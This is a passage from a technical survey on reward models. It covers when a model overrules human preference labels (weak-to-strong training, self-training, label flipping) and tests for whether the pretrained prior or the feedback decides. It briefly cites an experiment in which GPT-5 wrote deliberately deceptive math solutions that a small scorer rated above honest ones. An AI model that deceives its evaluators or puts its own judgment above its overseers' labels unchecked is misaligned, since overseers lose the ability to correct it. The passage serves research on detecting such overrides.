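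*Dual Consensus* (2026) instead changes the voting method, because the majority answer can be systematically wrong on hard problems. The model samples answers in two stages, using the second to explore alternatives to the first, so that the pseudo-label doesn't depend on a single vote.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of problems have something in common. Wrong votes don't always harm training, because errors that push the model in different directions partly cancel when training averages over the batch, though a shared error does not. The paper studies problems with checkable answers, but a length bias in a reward model would also be a shared error.

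## When is the model right to overrule the people who labeled?

A reward model that reproduced every human label would also reproduce every labeling mistake. If its base model already knows more about a subject than the labelers do, the reward model may serve them better by contradicting some of their choices. This argument for overriding labels gets stronger as models take on work that people find hard to check.

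### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human labelers. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then learned from those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels and calculated

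performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher)

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones. In an experiment with photographs, the teacher was right 56.6 percent of the time, and the student trained on its labels was right 64.2 percent of the time. The same student model trained on correct labels was right 74.9 percent of the time. The teacher's labels recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the correctly trained student, or about 42 percent of the gap.

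The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but they recovered only about a quarter with the smallest teacher. Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

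### A loss that backs the student's opinion

To encourage disagreement, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions:

(1 − α) · CE(*f*, *w*) + α · CE(*f*, *h*)

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, *w* is the teacher's, and *h* is the student's hard prediction, which is 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of each batch falls above it. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a label. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

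This is the same as training on a single mixed label:

(1 − α)*w* + α*h*

Suppose a teacher and a student model judge whether an answer is accurate. The teacher gives a 30 percent chance that it is, and the student gives 90 percent, which is above the threshold and so is rounded up to 1. With α at 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on this label makes the student slightly less sure, but it still judges the answer accurate. The teacher's label alone would have pulled the student toward 0.3.

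Even if the teacher had assigned the answer a probability of 0, the mixed label would have been 0.75. At this weight, the teacher's label for an example cannot override the student's prediction for that example. The labels can still influence the student through other examples, and they have full weight at the start, when the student is first learning what to predict. But if the student starts out confident and wrong, the loss preserves its mistake in the same way.

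On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest teacher was paired with the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

One test suggests that this success may be fragile. Burns and colleagues added a sentence stating the teacher's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could easily copy it. The student then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average with ordinary training and about 5 percent with the confidence loss. Students had apparently done well partly because their teachers' mistakes were hard for them to predict. Human mistakes could be easier to predict, since language models learn from text that people wrote.

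### Why reward models gained less

On the ChatGPT comparisons, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues do not determine the cause, but their other experiments offer some clues.

Large student models began to fit their teachers' mistakes well before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point, which requires correct labels, added about 5 percentage points, so fitting those mistakes explains only a small part of the shortfall. Training through a series of increasingly large models helped with chess but not with reward modeling.

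Extra training on unlabeled text helped more. Before the students saw any preference labels, the team trained them to predict the conversations and all the candidate answers, including the ones people had ranked worst. This raised the gap recovered by 10 to 20 points. Combined with ideal stopping, the gain was larger, and the gap recovered reached 30 to 40 percent. This suggests that the features people care about were not salient enough in the pretrained models. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the students may also have learned something new from the text.

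Another possible reason is that a model can't work out a preference from knowledge alone. A strong model can find the best move in a chess puzzle regardless of its teacher's labels. But whether a group of labelers likes short answers is a fact about those labelers, and if the teacher didn't learn it from their choices, the student has no other source for it.

The reward modeling test also counted people's choices as correct, so it can detect cases where a large model overrules a small one and agrees with people, but not cases where a model is right and people are wrong.

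### What later work changed

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60 percent of the time can reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time. If both are right on 45 percent of the questions, at least one is right on 70 + 60 − 45 = 85 percent, which leaves room for improvement. If the teacher already gets everything right that the student does, at least one is right on only 70 percent. A student's opinion is therefore most useful when its errors differ from the teacher's, which size alone does not guarantee.

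*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities* found that student models got worse when they trained on their own outputs, because they were overconfident and the outputs lacked variety. It also found that different skills improved fairly independently, so success in one skill is weak evidence about another. Its remedy uses reward models to select the most useful training data, which makes it harder to apply when the reward model itself is in doubt.

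Internal Coherence Maximization went further and used no teacher, but it could only find preferences that the pretrained model already associated with a better answer.

### How correct neighbors fix a mistake

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model can correct its pseudo-labels if the mistakes lie among enough correctly labeled neighbors. Two items are neighbors if small changes can make them nearly identical, as with two versions of one photograph. Training pushes the model to match the pseudo-labels and penalizes it for treating such versions differently.

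The proof assumes that neighbors nearly always share a true label. It also assumes expansion, which means that any small group of items from one class, together with its neighbors in that class, is at least *c* times as large as the group alone.

Suppose that 1,000 answers are good but 100 of them have the pseudo-label "bad". Consider a student that copies 50 of these mistakes and always gives neighbors the same label. If *c* is 4, the 50 answers and their neighbors number at least 200, and the student has to classify them all as bad. Only 50 of those classifications match the pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts at least 150 correct labels. It also contradicts the 50 wrong labels that it did not copy, for a total of at least 200 disagreements. A student that classifies all 1,000 answers as good has only 100. The student therefore fits the pseudo-labels better by correcting all the mistakes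 than by copying half of them, even though nobody has told it which labels are wrong.

The theorem limits the student's error to

2/(*c* − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of items whose true label changes under the small changes that define neighbors. If 10 percent of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong and *c* is 6, the limit is 4 percent plus 2.4μ. The result requires that *c* exceed 3 and that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels be wrong in every class, so a good average is not enough.

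The argument fails when mistakes are systematic. In the earlier round of self-training, all 80 wrong pseudo-labels were on pairs in which the accurate answer was shorter. If such pairs are mainly neighbors of one another, a student model can reproduce all 80 mistakes with almost no penalty.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend the theory to teachers that leave some items unlabeled, and to students that treat most neighbors alike but not all of them. They tested it on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier that used a language model's representation of each review. These are the error rates in percent on reviews that the rule labeled, with the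 worst of five training runs for the student:

| True sentiment | Rule's error | Student's error | Measured expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Positive | 33 | 35 | 0.50 |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The last column measures how well paraphrases connect correctly labeled reviews to wrongly labeled ones, though on a different scale from *c*. This connection was weaker for positive reviews, as the theory would predict. With only two classes, the result illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The rule also made three times as many mistakes on positive reviews as on negative ones, and in the earlier image and comment experiments, classes and groups that started with more errors gained less.

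On reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible", the student did far better than guessing, with errors of 16 and 29 percent. But a student that only counts words could have given all its weight to those two and reproduced the teacher's rule exactly. To improve on the labels, the student has to find the teacher's mistakes hard to fit, which agrees with the experiment in which Burns and colleagues put the teacher's verdict in the prompt. They also found that students became much more accurate than the labels when the teacher's mistakes were random, but gained little from equally accurate labels when they could compute the teacher's rule from their own features.

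A developer can estimate expansion from a sample, as Lang and colleagues did, but only with true labels for that sample. The developer therefore still needs some trusted labels to decide whether to trust a model to correct people.

### Coherence as a limit on fitting the labels

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general argument for the prior. It treats the pull toward coherent answers as regularization, a penalty that stops a learner from fitting accidents in a small set of labels. Take a complete set of answers, one for every prompt, labeled or not. If the pretrained model gives the whole set a probability *P*, then describing it takes about *B* = −log₂ *P* bits. Answers that predict one another well take fewer bits. The method picks the set with the highest value of

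share of labels matched − √[(2*B* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / (2*N*)]

where *N* is the number of labels and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose one set of answers matches every label and takes 400 bits, while another matches 94 percent and takes 200 bits. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the second set scores higher, 0.49 to 0.37, so the method overrules 6 percent of the labels. If the bit counts stay the same, the first set scores higher once there are more than about 9,400 labels. But *B* also includes the bits for the unlabeled prompts. If a developer adds labels and prompts in proportion, and each new prompt adds as many bits as the old ones did, the penalty hardly changes and the second set keeps winning. The paper warns that too many unlabeled prompts can overwhelm the labels.

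Under the theorem, the best prior is the one closest to the process that generates the correct answers. The paper assumes that a pretrained model is the closest one available, and justifies this by the size of the training data. It also acknowledges that "best" here means maximizing a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases. Another method could do better in typical cases, and the paper did not compare coherence with other kinds of regularization.

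The model is most plausibly right to overrule its labelers on questions of fact. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to mathematics problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The deceptive solutions scored higher when the small model used only the probability of each solution, but the honest ones scored higher when the score depended on how well solutions to related problems predicted one another.

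Too much optimization for coherence can still make a model's answers worse. A model with a billion parameters improved from 25 to 36 percent on school mathematics after 40 rounds of coherence optimization, but the best round of each run averaged 46 percent. Picking the best round exaggerates the peak, though the paper also reports runs that collapsed onto coherent but poor answers. It recommends stopping early, but choosing a good stopping point requires labels.

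Pretraining data is a doubtful guide to labelers' preferences because it shows what people write, which may differ from what a particular group of labelers would choose. Christian and colleagues built reward models on Llama and Gemma and trained them on the same comparisons, but the models ranked "freedom" and "love" differently. The priors from Llama and Gemma disagree, so they cannot both be the best guide to the same labelers, and nothing in the pretraining data shows which is closer.

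### Relabeling what people chose

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to human preference data for image generators in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*. A person who compares two images may prefer the composition of one and the details of the other, but the data usually records a single winner. The researchers argue that such labels pull training in contradictory directions.

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* introduces Semi-DPO, a method that keeps the human label only for pairs in which one image is better in every respect. It trains a generator on these pairs, uses that generator's own preferences to label the rest, and repeats the process. The paper reports better alignment with people's preferences on several dimensions than any earlier method, with no new human labels. But according to its project page, several reward models, not people, decide whether one image is better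 in every respect.

The conflicting pairs are also the only ones that show how people trade one quality against another, just as only the ten conflict pairs could separate accuracy from length. After the filter, the generator has to label the conflicting pairs based on something other than the trade-offs people made. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) similarly criticizes training only on pairs without conflicts for wasting data and leaving the ambiguity unresolved.

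Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, start from the concern that incorrect and ambiguous pairs hold reward models back. Their remedy for a label that reward models dispute is to flip it. If the label was a slip, this turns a harmful example into a useful one. If it was deliberate, flipping does more damage than throwing it away, as the earlier 100 comparisons show. The table gives the average loss of two rules, one that always favors the accurate answer and one that always favors the longer one:

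| The ten conflict labels | Accuracy rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| Discarded | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Flipped | 0.327 | 0.127 |

A vote among several reward models protects against errors that only some of them make. If all of them learned to favor longer responses, they would disagree with all ten labels, and the corrected data would then appear to confirm their predictions.

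A gentler approach is to weaken a doubtful label. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues soften labels where the preference seems weak. A label of 0.7, for example, still favors the person's choice. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead changes how much each pair counts. Giving a pair less weight can remove the influence of the person's choice, but it does not reverse that choice.

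### Noise or a minority's view

The main objection to all these methods is that a disputed label may be someone's real preference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that standard methods assume everyone wants the same thing and so overlook differences between annotators. If 30 percent of people prefer short answers and a developer flips their labels, the data will show unanimous support for long ones. A reward model could have learned the real split from the original labels.

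Defenders of relabeling can reply that much of the disagreement is noise. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have reported significant noise in their preference data. The survey also describes research by Im and Li, who found that noisier feedback makes a trained model more likely to fail on new examples.

The reply is fair, but random noise justifies fewer label changes than relabeling methods often make. Suppose 90 percent of people prefer A, but a random 20 percent of labels record the opposite preference by mistake. A then gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the labels. Random mistakes make the preference look weaker, but they can't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels. They may justify correcting individual labels, but not overruling a clear majority on a whole type of question. To do that, a developer needs evidence that labelers share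 a mistake, such as belief in the same myth.

One label per pair is not enough to separate noise from disagreement. If everyone prefers long answers but slips 30 percent of the time, the data look the same as if 30 percent of people truly prefer short ones. Asking the same people again would help, because a person's two answers will match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time if the cause is random slips, but nearly always if it is taste. However, a person can repeat a mistake, so consistency does not prove that a choice was well informed.

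Some methods try to keep the disagreement. The survey describes EM-DPO, which learns how common different types of preference are and which answers suit each. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single weak teacher with several to imitate the variety of human opinions. But weak models may differ because of missing knowledge rather than taste, so they are an imperfect substitute for asking different people.

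### What it means to be right

Whether an override is justified depends on what the labelers were asked to judge. If they were asked to pick the more accurate answer, a model can be right even when it disagrees with all of them. Water on top of Mont Blanc boils at about 85 °C even if every labeler chooses "100 °C". A developer can check the model's answer against a measurement, a proof or a program that runs. A reward model that prefers the correct answer here will predict the labelers' choices less well, so agreement with them is the wrong test of its accuracy.

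Other labels record whether an answer meets a shared standard, such as a written rule that answers should be polite and follow the user's instructions. A model can apply the rule more carefully than a tired labeler, so its labels should be compared with those of several careful people who have read the rule and discussed the hard cases. In the Alpaca experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on its own labels predicted the majority vote of four people slightly better than one trained on single human labels. This supports correcting individual labels toward the group's judgment, but not letting a model change the rule. If careful people still disagree after discussion, the rule itself probably needs revision.

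In matters of personal taste, the person's own considered choice is the standard. Someone who loves poems about the sun is not mistaken just because most readers prefer other poems, or because most pretrained models score other poems higher. A model can predict what the person would like before they have labeled anything, and it can flag a choice as a possible mistake when it conflicts with many of their other choices, but only the person can confirm that it was one.

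A labeler may prefer an answer because its facts are right, because it follows the instructions, or because its tone is pleasant, and a single comparison often mixes these reasons. If developers asked about accuracy, instructions and tone separately, they could let a model correct the accuracy judgments against outside evidence and leave the tone judgments to the labeler.

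## How can one tell that the prior, not the feedback, is deciding?

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide for finding overrides. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained 56 reward models on HH-RLHF, swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs. With 10 percent of pairs swapped, a small model's accuracy on 8,552 held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model picked a different winner in 11.3 percent of them. Most of these changes canceled out, since about 6.1 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2 percent went from wrong to right.

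Ten tests examine more directly what determines a model's judgments. Some involve retraining the model with one factor changed, while others examine an existing model.

### Reverse or shuffle the labels

The most direct test is the label reversal that defines an override. The developer reverses only the labels that conflict with the suspected prior, such as those on pairs where the accurate answer is shorter, then retrains the model and counts how many of its judgments change on held-out pairs of that kind. Nearly all of these judgments should change if the labels determine them.

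Score gaps show more than a count does. Let *d* be the gap in favor of the answer that people chose, and *d*′ the gap in favor of that same answer after training on reversed labels. Then

part that follows the labels = (*d* − *d*′) / 2

part that stays the same = (*d* + *d*′) / 2

If *d* is −1.0 and *d*′ is −1.6, the labels contribute 0.3 and everything else contributes −1.3, so the model rejects people's choice either way. The judgment changes only when the labels' contribution is larger in magnitude than the contribution from everything else.

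Reversing every label in the data set is much less informative, because even a model that uses only length will then reverse its judgments.

Shuffling the labels removes their information instead of inverting it, so any consistent preference that remains must come from somewhere else. This may explain SSPO's good results with half its labels swapped. When Wu swapped half the labels, the small model's accuracy fell to chance, but its scores still rose with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a Llama-based reward model scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench with the original labels and 53.2 percent with entirely random ones. Pretraining alone therefore did not produce the good judgments, though a score near 50 percent could still hide a strong preference for long answers.

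Retraining changes some judgments even when the labels stay the same, so the developer also needs a run with the original labels and a new random seed. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the 11.3 percent of judgments that changed in Wu's experiment did so because of the swapped labels. The result also depends on which labels are swapped. Swapping labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40 percent of the small model's judgments, while swapping them on the 30 percent with the largest gaps changed 23 percent.

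### Flip the labels inside a prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Reversing the labels on those examples is a version of the same test that takes little compute. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class from tasks such as sentiment classification, with the labels swapped, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that followed the examples would score well below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, while small models' scores hardly changed. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 percent, but instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance.

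Newer models show a more gradual change with size. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen3 base models 12 examples per prompt, once with natural label words such as "animal" and "food" and once with the words exchanged. They split the results much like the score gaps above. The figures are differences in log probability:

| Parameters | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning | Margin for the flipped label |
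|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Both parts grew with model size, but the part that follows the examples grew faster. A margin of 1.05 means the largest model gave the flipped label almost three times the probability of the natural one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning made both parts about 2.5 times larger, so their ratio barely changed.

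Other recent results are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), eight examples with inverted labels lowered a Llama model's accuracy on film reviews from 90.4 to 47.4 percent, so it followed the flipped labels about half the time. The paper concludes that small models cannot flip labels, but its main measure counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, and no answer can match both. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding the text in the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), getting a model to flip sentiment labels took many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona.

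Models that read images also have priors, for example that a peacock has two legs. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on images edited to contradict such priors. Sixteen labeled examples in the prompt raised accuracy on the edited images by 27.2 percentage points for a 235-billion-parameter model and by 15.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Small models gained less, and shuffling the labels on their examples made little difference.

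A model may also seem to follow flipped labels when it is only copying them. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, and accuracy on items from the other class fell to 12 percent or less. A flipped prompt should therefore contain both labels equally often. Recording probabilities also helps, because in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that labels often changed a model's confidence when its accuracy barely moved.

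A model that resists flipped labels in a prompt may still learn them in training. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that, on a task about following directions, prompting alone did poorly with flipped labels and fine-tuning did much better.

### Remove the unlabeled data

To test whether the unlabeled term is causing the override, the developer sets its weight λ to zero and retrains on the labels alone. If the model now agrees with people on the conflict pairs, the unlabeled data was the cause. If it still disagrees, the cause is more likely the base model or labels that are too few or inconsistent.

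Both runs should see each human label equally often, and each should use settings tuned for it. Otherwise, any difference between them may come from training length or a poor learning rate. The overall level of the scores can also distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues' unlabeled term lowered accuracy until they also pushed the scores in each labeled pair to average zero.

Removing data shows whether it matters, but not which part matters. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons in the prompt. On one data set, adding those comparisons raised a Qwen-based model's training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent. A developer who only removed the comparisons would have concluded that the user's feedback determined the model's predictions. But reversing which answers the user had chosen left 86 percent of initially correct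 predictions unchanged, on average across the models and data sets, so the models were largely ignoring those choices. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other clues in the examples, such as which questions the user had asked.

Running both tests together takes four training runs. These are invented score gaps for pairs in which people chose the shorter, accurate answer:

| Training data | Gap with original labels | Gap with reversed labels | Follows the labels | Stays the same |
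|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.8 | −2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Labels and pseudo-labels | −2.1 | −2.9 | 0.4 | −2.5 |

Without pseudo-labels, the human labels almost entirely determine the model's preferences. Adding pseudo-labels cuts the human labels' contribution to a fifth and introduces a strong, fixed preference for the longer answer.

### Change the base model

Pretraining still influences the reward model when λ is zero, so testing for that influence requires training a different base model on the same labels, as in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma. If the two reward models disagree more than two runs from the same base model do, pretraining determines some of the judgments. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels determine them, because base models learn from similar text and may share a prior.

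Changing the base model can also show that an apparent effect of feedback has another source. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, so the gain depended on something Qwen already had.

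Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved Qwen. Training may have strengthened a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, or Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Another explanation is that random rewards help any sufficiently strong model.

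Prompts can supply information too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A control with random feedback therefore shows what the base model and the prompt contribute together.

### Check the pairs that people labeled

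A much easier test is to measure how often the finished model agrees with its own training labels, with a separate figure for each kind of pair. A model that always favors the longer answer agrees with 90 of the 100 labels in the earlier example, but with none of the ten labels on conflict pairs.

Low agreement between the model and the human labels on one kind of pair is a warning sign that the prior is deciding, though the labels may be at fault. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched HH-RLHF for contradictory labels and had AI models confirm them. After DPO, the trained model's reward for the labeled winner was on average 0.22 lower than for the loser on the confirmed cases, but 0.72 higher on clean pairs. The trained model therefore tended to reject the same labels as the AI models, but they may share a prior, so this doesn't prove that the human labels were wrong.

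*RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model disagreed with, 25 percent of one data set and 20 percent of another. Training on the flipped labels gave better results than training on the originals, so counting every disagreement as an override would exaggerate the problem.

High agreement can also mislead. A large network can memorize the labels on conflict pairs and still favor length on new ones, so the developer should repeat the check on held-out pairs. A model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning and used another AI model to check it. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, the rate of correct choices with unsound reasons was 59 percent for one model and 40 percent for another.

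### Measure the gradient, not only the loss

Training software usually reports the size of each loss term, but the gradient determines how the parameters change. On the same batch of data, the developer can compute the gradient *g*_L of the label term and the gradient *g*_U of the unlabeled term, each including its weight. The label term's share is

‖*g*_L‖ / (‖*g*_L‖ + ‖*g*_U‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector. The angle between the two gradients matters too, because opposite directions mean that the terms are in conflict.

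In the earlier round of self-training, ten human labels favored the shorter, accurate answer and 80 pseudo-labels favored the longer one. The model began with a probability of 0.82 for the longer answer and settled at 0.89. Considering only the score gap on those pairs, each term contributed:

| Quantity | 10 human labels | 80 pseudo-labels | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 17.0 | 16.1 | 51% |
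| Gradient at the start | 8.2 | 14.6 | 36% |
| Loss at the end | 22.0 | 9.4 | 70% |
| Gradient at the end | 8.9 | 8.9 | 50% |

The human labels make up just over half the loss at the start, but the pseudo-labels have the larger gradient, so the model moves toward the longer answer. The human share of the loss then rises to 70 percent because the model more confidently rejects the answer people chose. At the end, the two gradients cancel, so the human share of the total gradient size is always 50 percent in this example, whichever labels the model has learned to follow. The developer should therefore measure the gradient share throughout training, especially early on.

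A small gradient doesn't always mean little influence. When a student and teacher network agree, their consistency loss has no gradient, but it will pull the student back toward the teacher as soon as a label moves the student away. Pretraining also influences the reward model, though it contributes no gradient during reward model training. Many optimizers rescale gradients before updating the parameters, so a loss term's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the update.

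### Ask people about the contested pairs

The tests so far show what influences a model, but not whether people would agree with the result. To find out, the developer can take a large pool of new pairs and compare the final model's choices with those of a model trained on labels alone. The developer then draws a random sample of the contested pairs, those on which the two models disagree, and asks people to judge them without seeing either model's choice.

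Suppose people side with the labels-only model on 124 of 200 contested pairs, or 62 percent. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 55 to 69 percent. Because it lies entirely above 50 percent, the unlabeled data is probably making these judgments worse. If people had sided with the final model 62 percent of the time, the unlabeled data would probably be helping.

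Average accuracy would hide this difference. If 4 percent of all pairs are contested, getting 38 percent of them right instead of 62 percent lowers overall accuracy by about one point. A random test set of 1,000 pairs would include only about 40 contested ones, and an overall accuracy of 75 percent on the 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than the drop.

Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 360 contested pairs. Asking three people about each of 200 pairs makes the verdict on each pair more reliable, but the sample size is still 200, not 600.

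The new judgments also have limits. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and 91 percent of the time they didn't point this out. Their real choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time. A developer should therefore measure how often people agree with one another, because 62 percent may be close to the highest agreement any model could reach.

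*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used fresh judgments in this way. For each of five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, the researchers made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. Across the features, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4 percent of the time. The features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. With only 100 pairs per feature, each feature's result has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

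These conflicts don't show that pretraining was responsible, because the reward models could have learned to favor lists from the labels themselves. In their training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the labelers chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time.

Human votes can expose other biases. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overvalue answers from certain language models and corrected this with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that judging AI evaluators only by their average agreement with people can hide such biases. All but one of the four models it compared had a length bias.

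### Check the prior against the data

When statisticians can write down a prior, they can use a related test, called a check for prior-data conflict, to see whether the data would be surprising if the prior were right. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) applies a method by Evans and Moshonov to a family of priors that includes the Beta distribution. The method uses the prior to calculate the probability of each possible result, then adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one observed.

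The earlier prior was worth 200 judgments, 160 of them for style A, and people then chose A in three of ten new comparisons. The sum is about 0.0012, which indicates a strong conflict, but the final estimate was still 0.78 in favor of A because the prior outweighed the labels. With thousands of comparisons at the same rate, the check would also find a conflict, but the labels would outweigh the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that a conflict may need no response if the data outweighs the prior.

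A conflict can go undetected in a small sample. If people had chosen A in one of three comparisons, the sum would be 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In an example from *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for medical trials, 18 of 40 patients responded to a treatment, and a similar check gave 0.50, which showed no sign of conflict. A flat prior makes every count equally likely, so the sum is always 1. But *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that a spread-out prior can avoid conflict and still bias the analysis.

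*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures how far the data moves the prior. A surprisingly large move indicates a conflict between the two.

To apply such a check to preferences, a developer needs a model that gives a probability for each choice before it receives any labels, such as a language model prompted to compare two answers. The developer can generate many sets of artificial labels from those probabilities and count how often they fit the model as poorly as the human labels do. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide usable probabilities before training because its scoring layer starts with random values.

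### Strengthen or weaken the prior

Another method is to strengthen or weaken the prior or the data slightly and see how the estimate changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) does this by raising either the prior or the likelihood (the probability of the data under each possible rate) to a power close to 1. Scaling the likelihood this way is like having slightly more or fewer observations.

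In the same example, raising the prior to the power 0.8 moves the estimate only from 0.776 to 0.770. Raising the likelihood to the power 1.25 moves it to 0.771. If the prior is worth *N* judgments and people make *n*, the change is roughly proportional to

*Nn* / (*N* + *n*)²

The estimate's sensitivity is largest when *N* and *n* are equal and small when either is much larger than the other. A stable estimate can therefore mean that either the labels or the prior dominates. The power-scaling paper cautions that finding no sensitivity doesn't prove a model is well behaved.

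The developer can learn more by increasing the weight of the human labels until the judgment reverses. In the example, each comparison would have to count more than 30 times. With ten human labels against 80 fixed pseudo-labels, each human label would have to count more than eight times. A neural network must be retrained for each new label weight, and the starting point may affect the result.

### Trace a judgment to its training data

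Influence functions estimate how a judgment would change if one training item counted slightly more, without retraining the model. If *f* is the score gap on a new pair and ℓ is the item's loss, the estimate is

−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For a large model, *H* is too big to compute exactly, so developers approximate it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used this method to detect labelers' biases in preference data.

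A developer could add up the influence estimates for human labels and pseudo-labels separately, but the totals can be badly wrong because influence functions are accurate for small changes, not for removing a whole source of data. In the self-training example, the final gap in favor of the longer answer is 2.08. Removing one pseudo-label would lower it by about 0.0125, so adding up the effects predicts that removing all 80 would leave a gap of 1.08, still in favor of the longer answer. But retraining without them would leave only the ten human labels on those pairs and reverse the judgment.

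### Costs and blind spots

Tests that need no retraining can identify suspicious kinds of pairs, which leaves the more expensive label reversals for those cases.

| Test | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
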